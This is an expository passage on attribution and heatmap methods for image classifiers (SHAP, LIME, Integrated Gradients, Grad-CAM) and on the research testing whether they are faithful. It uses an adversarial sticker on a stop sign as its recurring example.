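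SHAP also has the completeness property, because the changes in the network's output add up to the difference between its outputs for the full image and the fully covered one, whatever the order. An exact calculation needs the network's output for every combination of visible regions, which is about a million combinations for 20 regions. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible for more than 20 regions. Practical versions use a sample of the combinations. KernelSHAP, one such version, is LIME's regression with a particular choice of weights and no penalty. It gives the exact Shapley values when fitted to all the combinations.

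SHAP users must choose how to fill in a missing region. They can use a fixed colour, pixels from other images, or pixels that are likely given what remains visible. The last two options give the same result only when the regions are statistically independent, which neighbouring parts of a photograph are not.

### A worked example with two pixels

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a tiny network to show how both gradients and covering can miss a cause. Suppose that two pixels of a patch, p1 and p2, determine the score for the wrong class:

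F = 1 − ReLU(1 − p1 − p2)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. With both pixels at 0, F = 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. If only one pixel is 1, F = 1 − ReLU(0) = 1. With both at 1, F = 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. Either pixel alone raises F to 1, and raising the second doesn't change F further. Both pixels are 1 in the patched image and 0 in the baseline.

**Gradient.** At the patched image, the value inside the ReLU is −1. A tiny change to either pixel leaves it negative, so F stays at 1 and both gradients are 0.

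Covering p1 sets it to 0 and leaves p2 at 1, so F is still 1 and the attribution of p1 is 1 − 1 = 0. The attribution of p2 is also 0, by the same calculation.

**Integrated Gradients.** Both pixels equal α along the straight path. While α is below 0.5, the value inside the ReLU is positive and each pixel has a gradient of 1. Above 0.5, F is flat and the gradient is 0. The average gradient over the path is 0.5, so each pixel gets (1 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.5.

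**SHAP** averages each pixel's contribution over the orders in which the pixels can appear. If p1 appears first, it raises F from 0 to 1, and p2 then adds nothing. If p2 appears first, the contributions are reversed. Each pixel therefore gets 0.5.

Covering both pixels together brings F from 1 down to 0, so the patch as a whole clearly caused the score. The results differ because each calculation measures a different change:

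| Calculation | p1 | p2 | Change it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | a tiny change to one pixel of the patched image |
| Covering one pixel | 0 | 0 | removal of one pixel while the other stays |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | both pixels rising together from the baseline |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | one pixel appearing, averaged over both orders |

All the entries are correct. An investigator can use the zeros to tell whether removing one sticker would have prevented the error, but they would badly mislead anyone trying to find out whether the stickers had anything to do with it.

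LIME can give either answer, or something in between. There are four possible copies. With equal weights and no penalty, the fitted line gives each pixel 0.5. With weights of 1 for the original image, 0.5 for each copy with one pixel covered, and 0.1 for the copy with both covered, each pixel gets 0.2. As the weight on the last copy shrinks towards zero, so do the attributions, because F changes only in that copy.

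The baseline can also change the attributions. With a mid-grey baseline, where both pixels are 0.5, F is already 1 at the start of the path. Integrated Gradients and SHAP then give 0 to both pixels.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree in this example partly by luck. Sundararajan and colleagues show them disagreeing on F = min(x1, x2), with a baseline of 0 for both inputs and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the actual values. SHAP gives each input half, because neither can raise F without the other. The researchers call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

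These methods would agree on the invented patch with 100 pixels, because the pixels' effects on the difference between the two logits added up. With a neutral colour as the baseline, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and covering would all give each pixel 0.075. The disagreement comes from interactions, where the effect of one pixel depends on another, and real networks have many of them. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

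### Grad-CAM

Most heatmaps of patched images in research on adversarial patches come from Grad-CAM or a related method. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from a late layer of a convolutional network, usually the last convolutional one. This layer outputs a stack of small grids called activation maps, one for each filter. Let A(k, i, j) be the value of map k at position (i, j), and y(c) the logit of the chosen class c.

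The program first calculates the gradient of y(c) with respect to every value in every map. It averages these gradients over each map to get one weight per map:

weight(k, c) = average over positions of ∂y(c)/∂A(k, i, j)

It then adds up the maps, multiplied by their weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

heat(i, j) = ReLU(sum over k of weight(k, c) × A(k, i, j))

Finally, it enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolating between neighbouring cells. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want only the evidence for the class, and negative regions probably belong to other classes in the picture. When they kept the negative values, the maps located objects less accurately.

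If a network averages its feature vectors before the last step, the heat Grad-CAM gives each cell is f · w(c), the dot product of that position's feature vector and the class weights, scaled by a constant and with negative values set to zero. If a patch gets its influence from long feature vectors, as Yu and colleagues propose, the cells containing them should be bright when the vectors point towards the target class.

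Other networks have several more layers between the maps and the logit, so the gradient can differ between positions. Averaging removes these differences, so a filter whose activity matters only near the top of the image gets the same weight at the bottom. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient.

### Why a Grad-CAM cell is not a place in the image

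In VGG16, the network that misclassified a banana as a toaster, the last convolutional maps have 14 by 14 cells. The input image has 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers roughly 16 by 16 pixels in the enlarged heatmap. But the cell's value depends on a much larger area of the image.

VGG16 has five blocks of layers with 3-by-3 filters, and a step between blocks halves the grid's width and height. Each layer widens the receptive field by 2 pixels in the first block and by 32 in the fifth. After all thirteen convolutional layers and the steps between blocks, a cell's receptive field is 196 by 196 pixels. For a cell near the middle, that covers 77% of the image, while the square where the cell's colour appears covers 0.5%.

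Pixels near the centre of the receptive field usually have the most influence, so a bright cell often lies near its cause, but the calculation doesn't guarantee this. A sticker can change the values in cells beside it, and the heatmap will then be bright over a letter or the edge of the sign. Smooth interpolation also makes the heatmap look far more precise than the 14 by 14 grid of numbers behind it. In a transformer, attention can spread a patch's effect across the whole image, so a token's position in a late layer is an even less reliable sign of where the cause is.

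Using an earlier layer would give a more precise location, because its receptive fields are smaller and its grid is often finer. However, Selvaraju and colleagues report that the maps become much worse at distinguishing classes as the layer gets shallower.

### Costs and choices

| Method | Runs of the network | Main choices, apart from the output to explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | one forward, one backward | sign or size; multiplying by the pixel value |
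| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward | baseline; number of steps |
| Grad-CAM | one forward, one partial backward | layer |
| Occlusion | one forward per position | size, spacing and colour of the cover |
| LIME | one forward per copy | regions; cover; number and weights of copies; penalty |
| SHAP | one forward per combination of regions, usually a sample | regions; meaning of "missing"; size of the sample |

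Computing time matters if a car or a test laboratory has to produce heatmaps for many frames. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, measured about 52 milliseconds for a Grad-CAM map and about 1,160 milliseconds for Score-CAM, which replaces the gradients with one masked run per activation map. Unlike the gradient methods, occlusion, LIME and SHAP work without access to the weights, so an investigator could use them on a sealed product that accepts images and returns scores.

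### What a heatmap of the patched stop sign can show

At best, a heatmap for Speed Limit 45 is bright on the stickers. Grad-CAM often produces such a map for ordinary patches. Subramanya and colleagues put a patch in the top left corner of 50,000 photographs, covering about 8% of each. For a VGG network, on average 76% of the heat in the map for the wrong class fell inside the patch. Such a map shows reasonably well where the cause lies, but an investigator could already see the stickers.

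A heatmap has only one number per position, so it cannot show what the network took the stickers for. If an attacker made two sets of stickers with the same outline, one to make the network read Speed Limit 45 and the other to make it read Yield, both heatmaps could show the same bright shapes. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in an example where their map finds a cat but leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat". Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network.

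The map also doesn't explain why the network answered Speed Limit 45 rather than Yield. The bright area is evidence for Speed Limit 45, but it may support another class equally well. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a photograph of a blue grosbeak. The photograph's Grad-CAM map for the blue grosbeak class is nearly identical to its map for the grandala, another blue bird, because the blue body raises both logits.

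Their remedy is to explain the difference between two logits:

F = y(c) − γ × y(d)

where d is the rival class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. In Grad-CAM, this means replacing each map's weight with weight(k, c) − γ × weight(k, d) before adding up the maps. The team's default is γ = 0.6, with an average over the three most similar classes. To ask why Speed Limit 45 beat Yield, γ = 1 is the natural choice, because the class with the larger logit wins.

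Subtracting one finished heatmap from the other would not give the same result. Suppose the cell under a sticker contributes −1 to the Speed Limit 45 logit and −4 to the Stop logit. The sticker then helps Speed Limit 45 by 3 relative to Stop, and the contrastive map keeps that 3. Grad-CAM drops negative values, so the ordinary maps for both classes are zero at that cell. The ordinary Speed Limit 45 map would therefore miss the sticker, and so would the difference between the two maps.

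Zhang and colleagues tested the contrast on photographs of similar birds and cars. They covered the 5% of pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how much more the probability of the right class fell than the probability of its closest rival. On a set of 525 bird species, the figure rose from 0.174 with Grad-CAM to 0.192 with the contrast. The gain is modest, the team designed the measure for this test, and the experiment did not include adversarial patches.

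In DiffGradCAM, Piland and colleagues compare the chosen class with all the other classes together. They subtract from its logit either the mean of the other logits, the largest of them, or a smooth compromise that gives the largest ones the most weight. On 5,000 ordinary photographs and four standard networks, subtracting the mean produced heatmaps almost identical to Grad-CAM's, probably because averaging 999 classes leaves little that is specific to any of them. Subtracting the largest logit produced clearly different heatmaps, with a mean squared difference from Grad-CAM's of 0.03 to 0.09 on maps scaled from 0 to 1.

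For LISA-CNN and the art stickers, the largest rival would usually be Stop, so that version of DiffGradCAM would compare Speed Limit 45 with Stop. To compare Speed Limit 45 with Yield or Speed Limit 35 instead, the investigator would have to specify the rival, as in Finer-CAM.

Even a contrastive map can miss a sticker that works only by hiding part of the word STOP. If the covered area no longer contributes to either logit, its cell is dark in every version of Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients could show the lost evidence if it used an image of the clean sign as the baseline, but the investigator does not have that image.

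The bright areas of a contrastive map show which part of the sign favoured Speed Limit 45 over Yield, but not which pattern in that part did so. Grad-CAM has some of this information earlier, in the activation maps and their weights for each class, but loses it when it adds the maps together. An investigator could go back to the separate maps and find the few that made the difference, but would then need to know what each one responds to.

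## Tests of whether heatmaps reflect the network

A heatmap of the patched stop sign might be bright on the stickers only because black and white shapes on a red sign have sharp edges. An edge-detection program would highlight the same shapes without running the network. The important property of a heatmap is its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the network computes. An unfaithful heatmap can look just as plausible as a faithful one.

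A heatmap can satisfy mathematical guarantees such as completeness without reflecting the network. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, point out that a map giving every pixel the same score can satisfy several proposed properties, including adding up to the network's output. Nobody has a correct heatmap of a real network to compare others with, so most tests change something whose effect on a correct heatmap is known and check whether the heatmap being tested shows that effect.

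### Scrambled weights and scrambled labels

If a heatmap reflects the network, replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers should change the heatmap. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this test on Inception-v3 and on small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes. They randomised the last layer first and worked back towards the image, making new heatmaps at each stage.

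Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, so the team counted both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, which gives much cleaner pictures. It failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers the team randomised. The maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed too.

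The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the team compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and when the team included the signs in the comparison, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gave the same mixed result. Gupta and Arora (2019) explain in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* that this happens because an image multiplied by one random pattern looks much like the same image multiplied by another. An investigator who displays only the size of each attribution therefore discards its sign, which depended most on training.

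In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of the training examples but could only guess on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, and Integrated Gradients still showed the digit's shape. A viewer could easily have mistaken either map for a real explanation, although the network had learned nothing that applied to new digits.

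To repair the method, Gupta and Arora compute a map for every class and keep a pixel in the chosen class's map only if that class gives it the highest positive score or the lowest negative one. With random weights, every class is equally likely to meet this condition at a given pixel, so the chosen class keeps few pixels and its map goes almost blank. The repaired method therefore passes the weight test. For trained networks, the team judged the new maps comparable in quality to the old ones, but the quality of the old maps was itself in doubt. The rule can also delete a real cause. If a sticker pixel adds 2 to the Speed Limit 45 logit, 3 to the Speed Limit 35 logit and nothing to Stop, the rule removes it from the Speed Limit 45 map, even though it helped that class overtake Stop.

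### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures may have determined the result. In a picture of a single centred digit, a correct map highlights the digit. An untrained network may also respond to the digit, because the picture contains nothing else. The maps before and after randomisation would then look similar even if the method were perfectly faithful.

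They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, some pictures contained a rectangle or a circle as well as a digit. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, each image combined two small photographs, only one of which determined the label. For an image of an espresso and a baboon, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while an untrained network's map covered both.

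So Guided Backpropagation does depend on the weights, at least for some tasks. The evidence is example images from a few purpose-built tasks, and it doesn't show that the method is informative about the pictures on which it failed. A clean, tightly cropped stop sign is like the centred digit, but a sign with stickers contains two possible causes, as in the purpose-built tasks. Anyone with LISA-CNN's weights could randomise them and see whether the stickers stay bright in the heatmap.

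Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the test favours noisy heatmaps. A method does well when its maps before and after randomisation have little in common. One common measure of this, the structural similarity index (SSIM), includes the maps' covariance, which is how far they rise and fall together. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so they score almost as well as possible even though they contain no information about the network. Gradient maps of ReLU networks are noisy, which helps them pass. Grad-CAM maps are smooth, and when Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception-v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores were close to those of the two methods that failed.

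Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure when only part of the network is randomised. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can respond to it either, so a faithful map should stay dark there. ResNet-34 also has connections that carry values past a layer unchanged. When the team randomised single layers of that network, its logits stayed correlated with the original ones, so the correct explanation should have stayed similar too.

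The team then ranked the methods again, this time by blurring parts of the image in the order given by each heatmap and measuring how fast the class probability fell. Guided Backpropagation now did substantially better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer.

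Removal scores like these are unreliable, which weakens the evidence from this reversal. Tomsett and colleagues examined two of them on a classifier of small photographs, with statistics that psychologists use to check whether a test gives consistent results. The scores were unreliable for individual heatmaps, were sensitive to details of the calculation, and did not measure the same property as each other. Researchers had also chosen different ways to replace a removed pixel, mostly without giving a reason. When either of two pixels is enough to cause the error, as with p1 and p2 earlier, removing one leaves the error in place, so the score would count against a map that correctly highlighted both. The randomisation and removal tests disagree, and neither is reliable enough to justify rejecting the other's result.

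Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, extended the weight test to three detectors. They tried Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on 15 images, and graded by eye how much the maps changed. Every method scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5 and both versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1. The team concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the method. This is partly because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation is the same as the plain gradient there.

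The sample is small and the grading is subjective. According to the paper's text, every method passes on Faster R-CNN, but the captions to its example images describe Faster R-CNN as failing. Still, the dependence on the detector fits the argument in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) that a failed check applies to a particular combination of method, network and task, so a manufacturer could not rely on a pass obtained with someone else's detector.

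### Adding a constant that the network cancels

Suppose one programmer stores brightness as a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and another stores it as a number from −1 to 0. A small change to the network can make up for the difference exactly. A neuron in the first layer computes w · x + b, where w holds its weights and b is a constant. If every image x becomes x + m, the programmer replaces b with b − w · m, and the sum stays the same:

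w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b

Every later layer then receives the same numbers as before. The two networks give the same answer to every picture and have the same gradients, so their heatmaps should also be the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, checked this with a digit classifier that was right 98.3% of the time. In one experiment they shifted every pixel by −1, and in another they added a picture of a chequered box to every input.

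| Method | Every pixel shifted by −1 | Chequered picture added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | same map | same map |
| Gradient × pixel value | different map | different map |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | different map | different map |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline at the darkest value | same map | different map |

If a pixel's attribution is its gradient times its stored value, a black pixel with a gradient of 2 gets 2 × 0 = 0 when black is stored as 0, but 2 × (−1) = −2 when black is stored as −1. Under the same change, a white pixel's stored value goes from 1 to 0, so with the same gradient its attribution goes from 2 to 0. Like the choice of baseline, the storage convention can therefore determine whether the black or the white stickers appear dark in the heatmap, although the network behaves identically.

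The pattern from the chequered picture appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for every baseline the team tried. The team also used a hand-drawn cat to construct a shift that would give one particular image a heatmap of their choosing.

Integrated Gradients goes wrong here when the baseline doesn't match the way the image is stored. If the user adds m to both the image and the baseline, then (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′, the gradients along the path are the same, and the heatmap doesn't change. The darkest-value baseline passed the first experiment because it shifted with the pixel values. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data, which helps with some shifts but not with every transformation.

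Manufacturers are unlikely to add a chequerboard to their images, so the second experiment doesn't show how often heatmaps are wrong in practice. The first experiment is more realistic because programmers store images in different ways. An investigator who had the network's weights but not the code that prepares the images could pick the wrong baseline without noticing.

### Datasets in which the evidence is known

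A researcher who controls the training data can make only one part of the image useful for predicting the label. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) collected photographs of pairs of similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the bird itself did not help predict the label. They altered every image that had been given one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring part of the picture or changing its brightness. A network that labels new images correctly more than 95% of the time must be using the alteration.

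The researchers trained 100 such networks, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, they measured how much of each heatmap's total attribution fell inside the region that the alteration could affect, expecting nearly all of it to. They tested five methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A map of random numbers would score about 40%. None of the methods came consistently close to 100%.

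The result closest to chance came from a test on text. The team changed the articles in beer reviews so that only "a" or "the" indicated the label. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the network's total attention weight, which some researchers read as an explanation.

Heatmaps were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that one was missing. The network may detect the watermark and default to the other answer when it is absent, which leaves nothing in the picture to highlight. This is mildly encouraging for the stop sign, since a sticker is also a visible local mark. However, these networks learned to use the watermark during training, whereas LISA-CNN was not trained on the stickers that fooled it. SHAP also gave less attribution to faint watermarks than to obvious ones, although reviewers need the most help with faint ones.

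The expected score of nearly 100% may be too strict. High accuracy shows that the rest of the image rarely changes the answer, but the background may still change the logit. If the background moves a logit from 8 to 7 without changing the answer, an attribution method that explains the logit should attribute some of it to the background. Some of the 31% that SHAP put outside the region could therefore be correct.

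An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), compared heatmaps between pairs of networks and pairs of images, and found that some methods were more likely than others to highlight features that did not matter. Zhou and colleagues dispute the benchmark's assumption that a network trained to recognise backgrounds would use a foreground object that correlated with the label, because the network could have ignored the object and used only the background.

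*AttributionLab* (2023) avoids this uncertainty with a fully synthetic test setting. This makes the test less realistic, and the paper acknowledges that its settings may look primitive compared with real images and the networks trained on them. The scores in all these benchmarks are for methods and networks from 2019 to 2023, and newer ones may do better or worse.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a heatmap method, without relying on published scores, before using it to look for unknown problems. Developers train a network that is certain to rely on a known feature, then check that the heatmap highlights that feature. For a road-sign classifier, the feature could be a small sticker that appears only on signs with one label.

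### Small changes that redraw the heatmap

Attackers can optimise an image to change its heatmap, just as they can optimise one to change its label. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) looked for changes too faint for people to see that would alter the heatmap as much as possible without changing the label. They tried three goals: reducing the share of heat on the pixels that originally ranked highest, moving the heatmap's centre as far as possible, and concentrating the heat in a region chosen in advance. A program changed the image in up to 300 small steps, kept every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value, and returned the most altered heatmap for which the label had not changed.

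The team attacked plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT, developed by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. The main tests used 512 photographs that the network SqueezeNet had classified correctly. All three methods could give very different maps for images that looked the same. In the team's examples, the heat moved off the object to areas a person would consider irrelevant.

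*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) reports a stronger version of the attack. A barely visible change to the image could turn the heatmap into any map the researchers chose, while the probabilities of all the classes stayed about the same. Checking those probabilities would therefore not reveal the manipulation.

A ReLU network's gradient can jump even where its output does not. Each ReLU is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. As long as no ReLU switches, the network is linear and its gradient is constant. A ReLU switches when its input crosses zero. Its output is zero at that point, so the network's output does not jump. But the ReLU's slope changes between 0 and 1, so the network's gradient jumps. The network's output is like a surface of flat panels joined at their edges, where the slope changes suddenly from one panel to the next.

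A two-pixel network is enough to show this:

F = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)

F is the larger of the two pixel values. At x1 = 0.51 and x2 = 0.50, the ReLU is on, F is 0.51, and the gradient is 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. If the pixels swap values, each changes by only 0.01 and F is still 0.51. But the ReLU is now off, and the gradient is 0 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, so all the heat moves from the first pixel to the second.

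With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients also gives the full 0.51 to the first pixel before the swap and to the second after it, because the brighter pixel stays brighter along the whole path. SHAP's values hardly change, going from 0.26 and 0.25 before the swap to 0.25 and 0.26 after it. SmoothGrad, with noise much larger than 0.01, would average the gradients on both sides of the edge and give each pixel about 0.5.

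A deep network has many ReLUs, so even a short step can cross many edges. An attacker can't find the edges with gradients alone, because the gradient is constant on each panel and so doesn't indicate which direction would change it. Ghorbani and colleagues solved this by replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve during the search, then using the resulting image on the original network. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* gives a limit on how much a heatmap can change between two images. The limit grows with the distance between the images and with how sharply the network's output surface curves.

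Each gradient map in the two-pixel example is correct for its own image, but doesn't describe how the network treats all similar-looking images. These attacks are also worst cases found by deliberate search, whereas ordinary camera noise is not chosen to change the map. With a patched stop sign, though, an investigator would suspect a deliberate search, and an attacker already optimising the stickers could include the heatmap in the objective.

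### Networks trained to give misleading heatmaps

In 2019, Viering and colleagues and, separately, Heo and colleagues showed that changing a network, without altering the image, could make its heatmaps misleading while its answers stayed almost the same. A manufacturer could in principle use this to hide from a reviewer that its network depends on something it shouldn't use, such as a watermark.

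*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a mathematical reason why this is possible. Ordinary photographs are a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrangements, and they lie roughly on a thin surface within it. The training data determine what the network should output on that surface, but not how the output should change in directions that lead off it. Someone can therefore choose the slopes in those directions freely, even though the gradient includes them.

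Suppose, for example, that two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in ordinary images, and the network computes

F = x1 + k(x1 − x2)

On ordinary images the bracket is zero, so F = x1 for every k, and no test on those images could tell apart networks with different values of k. But the gradient is 1 + k for the first pixel and −k for the second. With k = 0, all the heat is on the first pixel, and with k = −1, it is all on the second. With k = 10, the gradients are 11 and −10, and both pixels look very important.

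Patched images differ from ordinary ones, and the two networks can respond to them differently. If an attacker sets the first pixel to 1 and the second to 0, F is 1 when k = 0 but 11 when k = 10. The second network's odd gradients are therefore a sign of a real weakness, although they do not help explain its answers to ordinary photographs. Normal training does not determine k, so an honest manufacturer's network may have large slopes of this kind by accident.

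### Networks trained on attacked images

Adversarial training reduces these slopes. At each step, the training program alters the images to make the network do as badly as possible, within a limit on the size of the change, then adjusts the weights so the network gives the right answers for the altered images. This makes networks more robust, and researchers noticed that it also removes much of the speckle from their gradient maps. What remains follows the outlines of objects more closely.

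Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer a theory of why the maps become sparse, meaning that most of their values are close to zero. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, and let g(i) be the gradient at pixel i. For small ε, the most damaging change moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction hurts, so the output shifts by about

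ε × sum of |g(i)| over all pixels

Training has to keep this sum small for the network to resist the attack. In the example with two equal pixels, the sum is 1 when k is 0 and 21 when k is 10, so adversarial training would rule out the network with k = 10. It would not favor k = 0 over k = −1 or the reverse, since the sum is 1 for both, although their heatmaps highlight different pixels.

Keeping the sum small also favours using a few strong pixels over many weak ones. Suppose pixel A differs by 1 between two classes and pixel B differs by 0.5, and a linear network needs their scores to differ by 1. It could use weights of 1 on A and 0 on B, which sum to 1, or weights of 0.8 and 0.4, which sum to 1.2. The first sum is smaller, so B would not appear in the heatmap. If the attacker were instead limited by the square root of the sum of squared changes, the damage would depend on the square root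 of the sum of squared weights. That is 1 for the first choice and about 0.89 for the second, so the second would be better and B would appear in the heatmap.

Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for two-class networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. As the data and the number of neurons grow and the attack limit shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier with the highest possible accuracy. Among classifiers with that accuracy, it has the smallest combination of average gradient size, measured by the sum above, and overall complexity. The training method in the proof matches ordinary adversarial training only for certain ways of scoring errors, and the proof does not cover deep networks.

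Their experiments suggest the effect is more general. In ResNet18 networks trained on small photographs, and in ready-made ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet, training against stronger attacks gave sparser gradients. Even a small attack limit made the gradients sparser, with accuracy close to that of normal training. Larger limits reduced accuracy on clean images, as usual. Training against attacks limited by the sum of squares did not increase sparsity on the team's summary measure, which is what the example with A and B would suggest.

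A sparse map is easier to read but not necessarily more faithful. Adversarial training changes the network, but the gradient is computed exactly with or without it. The speckle in an ordinary network's map may accurately show how many pixels an attacker could use. Lunk and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis of linear classifiers by Bhusal and colleagues, which found that adversarial training made heatmaps sparser and more stable when the input changed slightly, but could make them less stable with respect to the output.

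The networks in these experiments were trained to resist faint changes to every pixel. A sticker changes pixels by far more than ε, the limit used in that training, and can move the image across many of the boundaries between the network's linear regions at once. A clean gradient map from such a network is therefore not evidence that the network would resist a patch.

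## What has been proved about the limits of attribution

A failed test may expose a fixable flaw in one heatmap method, but a proof can cover a whole family of methods, including ones nobody has invented yet. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved such a result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. It applies when an engineer has a heatmap of a clean stop sign and wants to know whether changing the pixels in one corner would change the label. That question is about altered signs, which the heatmap doesn't describe.

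### Reading a heatmap as a statistical test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the engineer's inference as a hypothesis test. The engineer picks a pixel and a range of values around its current one. The null hypothesis is that the model's output stays constant over that range, and the alternative is that it varies significantly. The test can be any rule that uses attributions to choose between the two hypotheses, such as "the pixel matters if its attribution is above 0.1".

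Sensitivity and specificity measure how good the rule is. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule indicates variation when there is some, and specificity is the probability that it indicates none when there is none. A perfect rule has 1 for both. Ignoring the heatmap and tossing a coin that lands on "matters" 70% of the time gives a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 for any such coin, and the team calls this random guessing.

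The theorem applies to attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, each pixel's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The class of models must also be moderately rich, which in practice means that it includes functions made of straight pieces, as ReLU networks do. Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that every rule satisfies

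specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

So without further knowledge of the model, the engineer cannot conclude that the rule beats the coin.

### Two models with the same attribution

Suppose a model takes a single number, the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 2. The baseline is 0 and the pixel's current value is 1.

- Model A: f(x) = x
- Model B: f(x) = x up to 1, and 2 − x above 1

Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the pixel an attribution of 1 in both. But brightening the pixel to x = 1.5 raises A's output to 1.5 and lowers B's to 0.5.

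If the engineer's rule is to answer "brightening raises the output" 90% of the time when the attribution is 1, the answer will be right 90% of the time for A and 10% for B. No rule based only on the attribution can distinguish A from B, because the number is the same for both. B is an ordinary function, and x − 2 × ReLU(x − 1) gives the same values.

Conversely, two models that behave identically near the input can have attributions of opposite sign. Model C, f(x) = x + 4 × ReLU(0.5 − x), is identical to A for every brightness above 0.5, but it returns 2 at the baseline, so the pixel's attribution is 1 − 2 = −1.

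With thousands of pixels, completeness fixes only the total, so the way a method divides that total might still reveal something about nearby behaviour. Linearity rules this out when the model is a sum of one-pixel functions, because the trick from the one-pixel case then works on any of the pixels. For every model that a rule gets right, the team can therefore construct an equally simple model that the rule gets wrong.

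In the one-pixel example, the attribution shows that setting the brightness back to 0 would lower the output by exactly 1. Asking whether different pixel values in the same place would change the class involves many values other than 0, and the attribution guarantees nothing about those. A heatmap of the clean sign made with a black baseline might give some idea of what blacking out a region would do, but not of what a white sticker or an optimised pattern would do.

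Completeness solved the problem of saturation, but *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that it contradicts a natural local rule, that a pixel should get zero attribution if the output does not depend on it near the input. If the output rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel moves from its baseline to its current value, and is flat around that value, the local rule requires an attribution of 0 and completeness requires 1. Because one number cannot describe both, a user has to decide whether to ask about the change from the baseline or about the output's behaviour near the image.

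### Ordinary trained networks

Models A and B were built as illustrations, and training might rarely produce such pairs. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data and computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients for various features. They compared the attributions with how each network behaved when a feature changed. One task was to use the attributions to tell whether the output rose or fell as a feature increased, for example on a dataset of wine quality. Another was to tell whether the output changed with a feature at all, for example on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

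In both tasks, the pairs of sensitivity and specificity were close to those random guessing would give. Some rules were right more than half the time, but only because one answer was correct more often than the other. If 90% of features matter, a person who always answers "matters" is right 90% of the time without looking at a heatmap.

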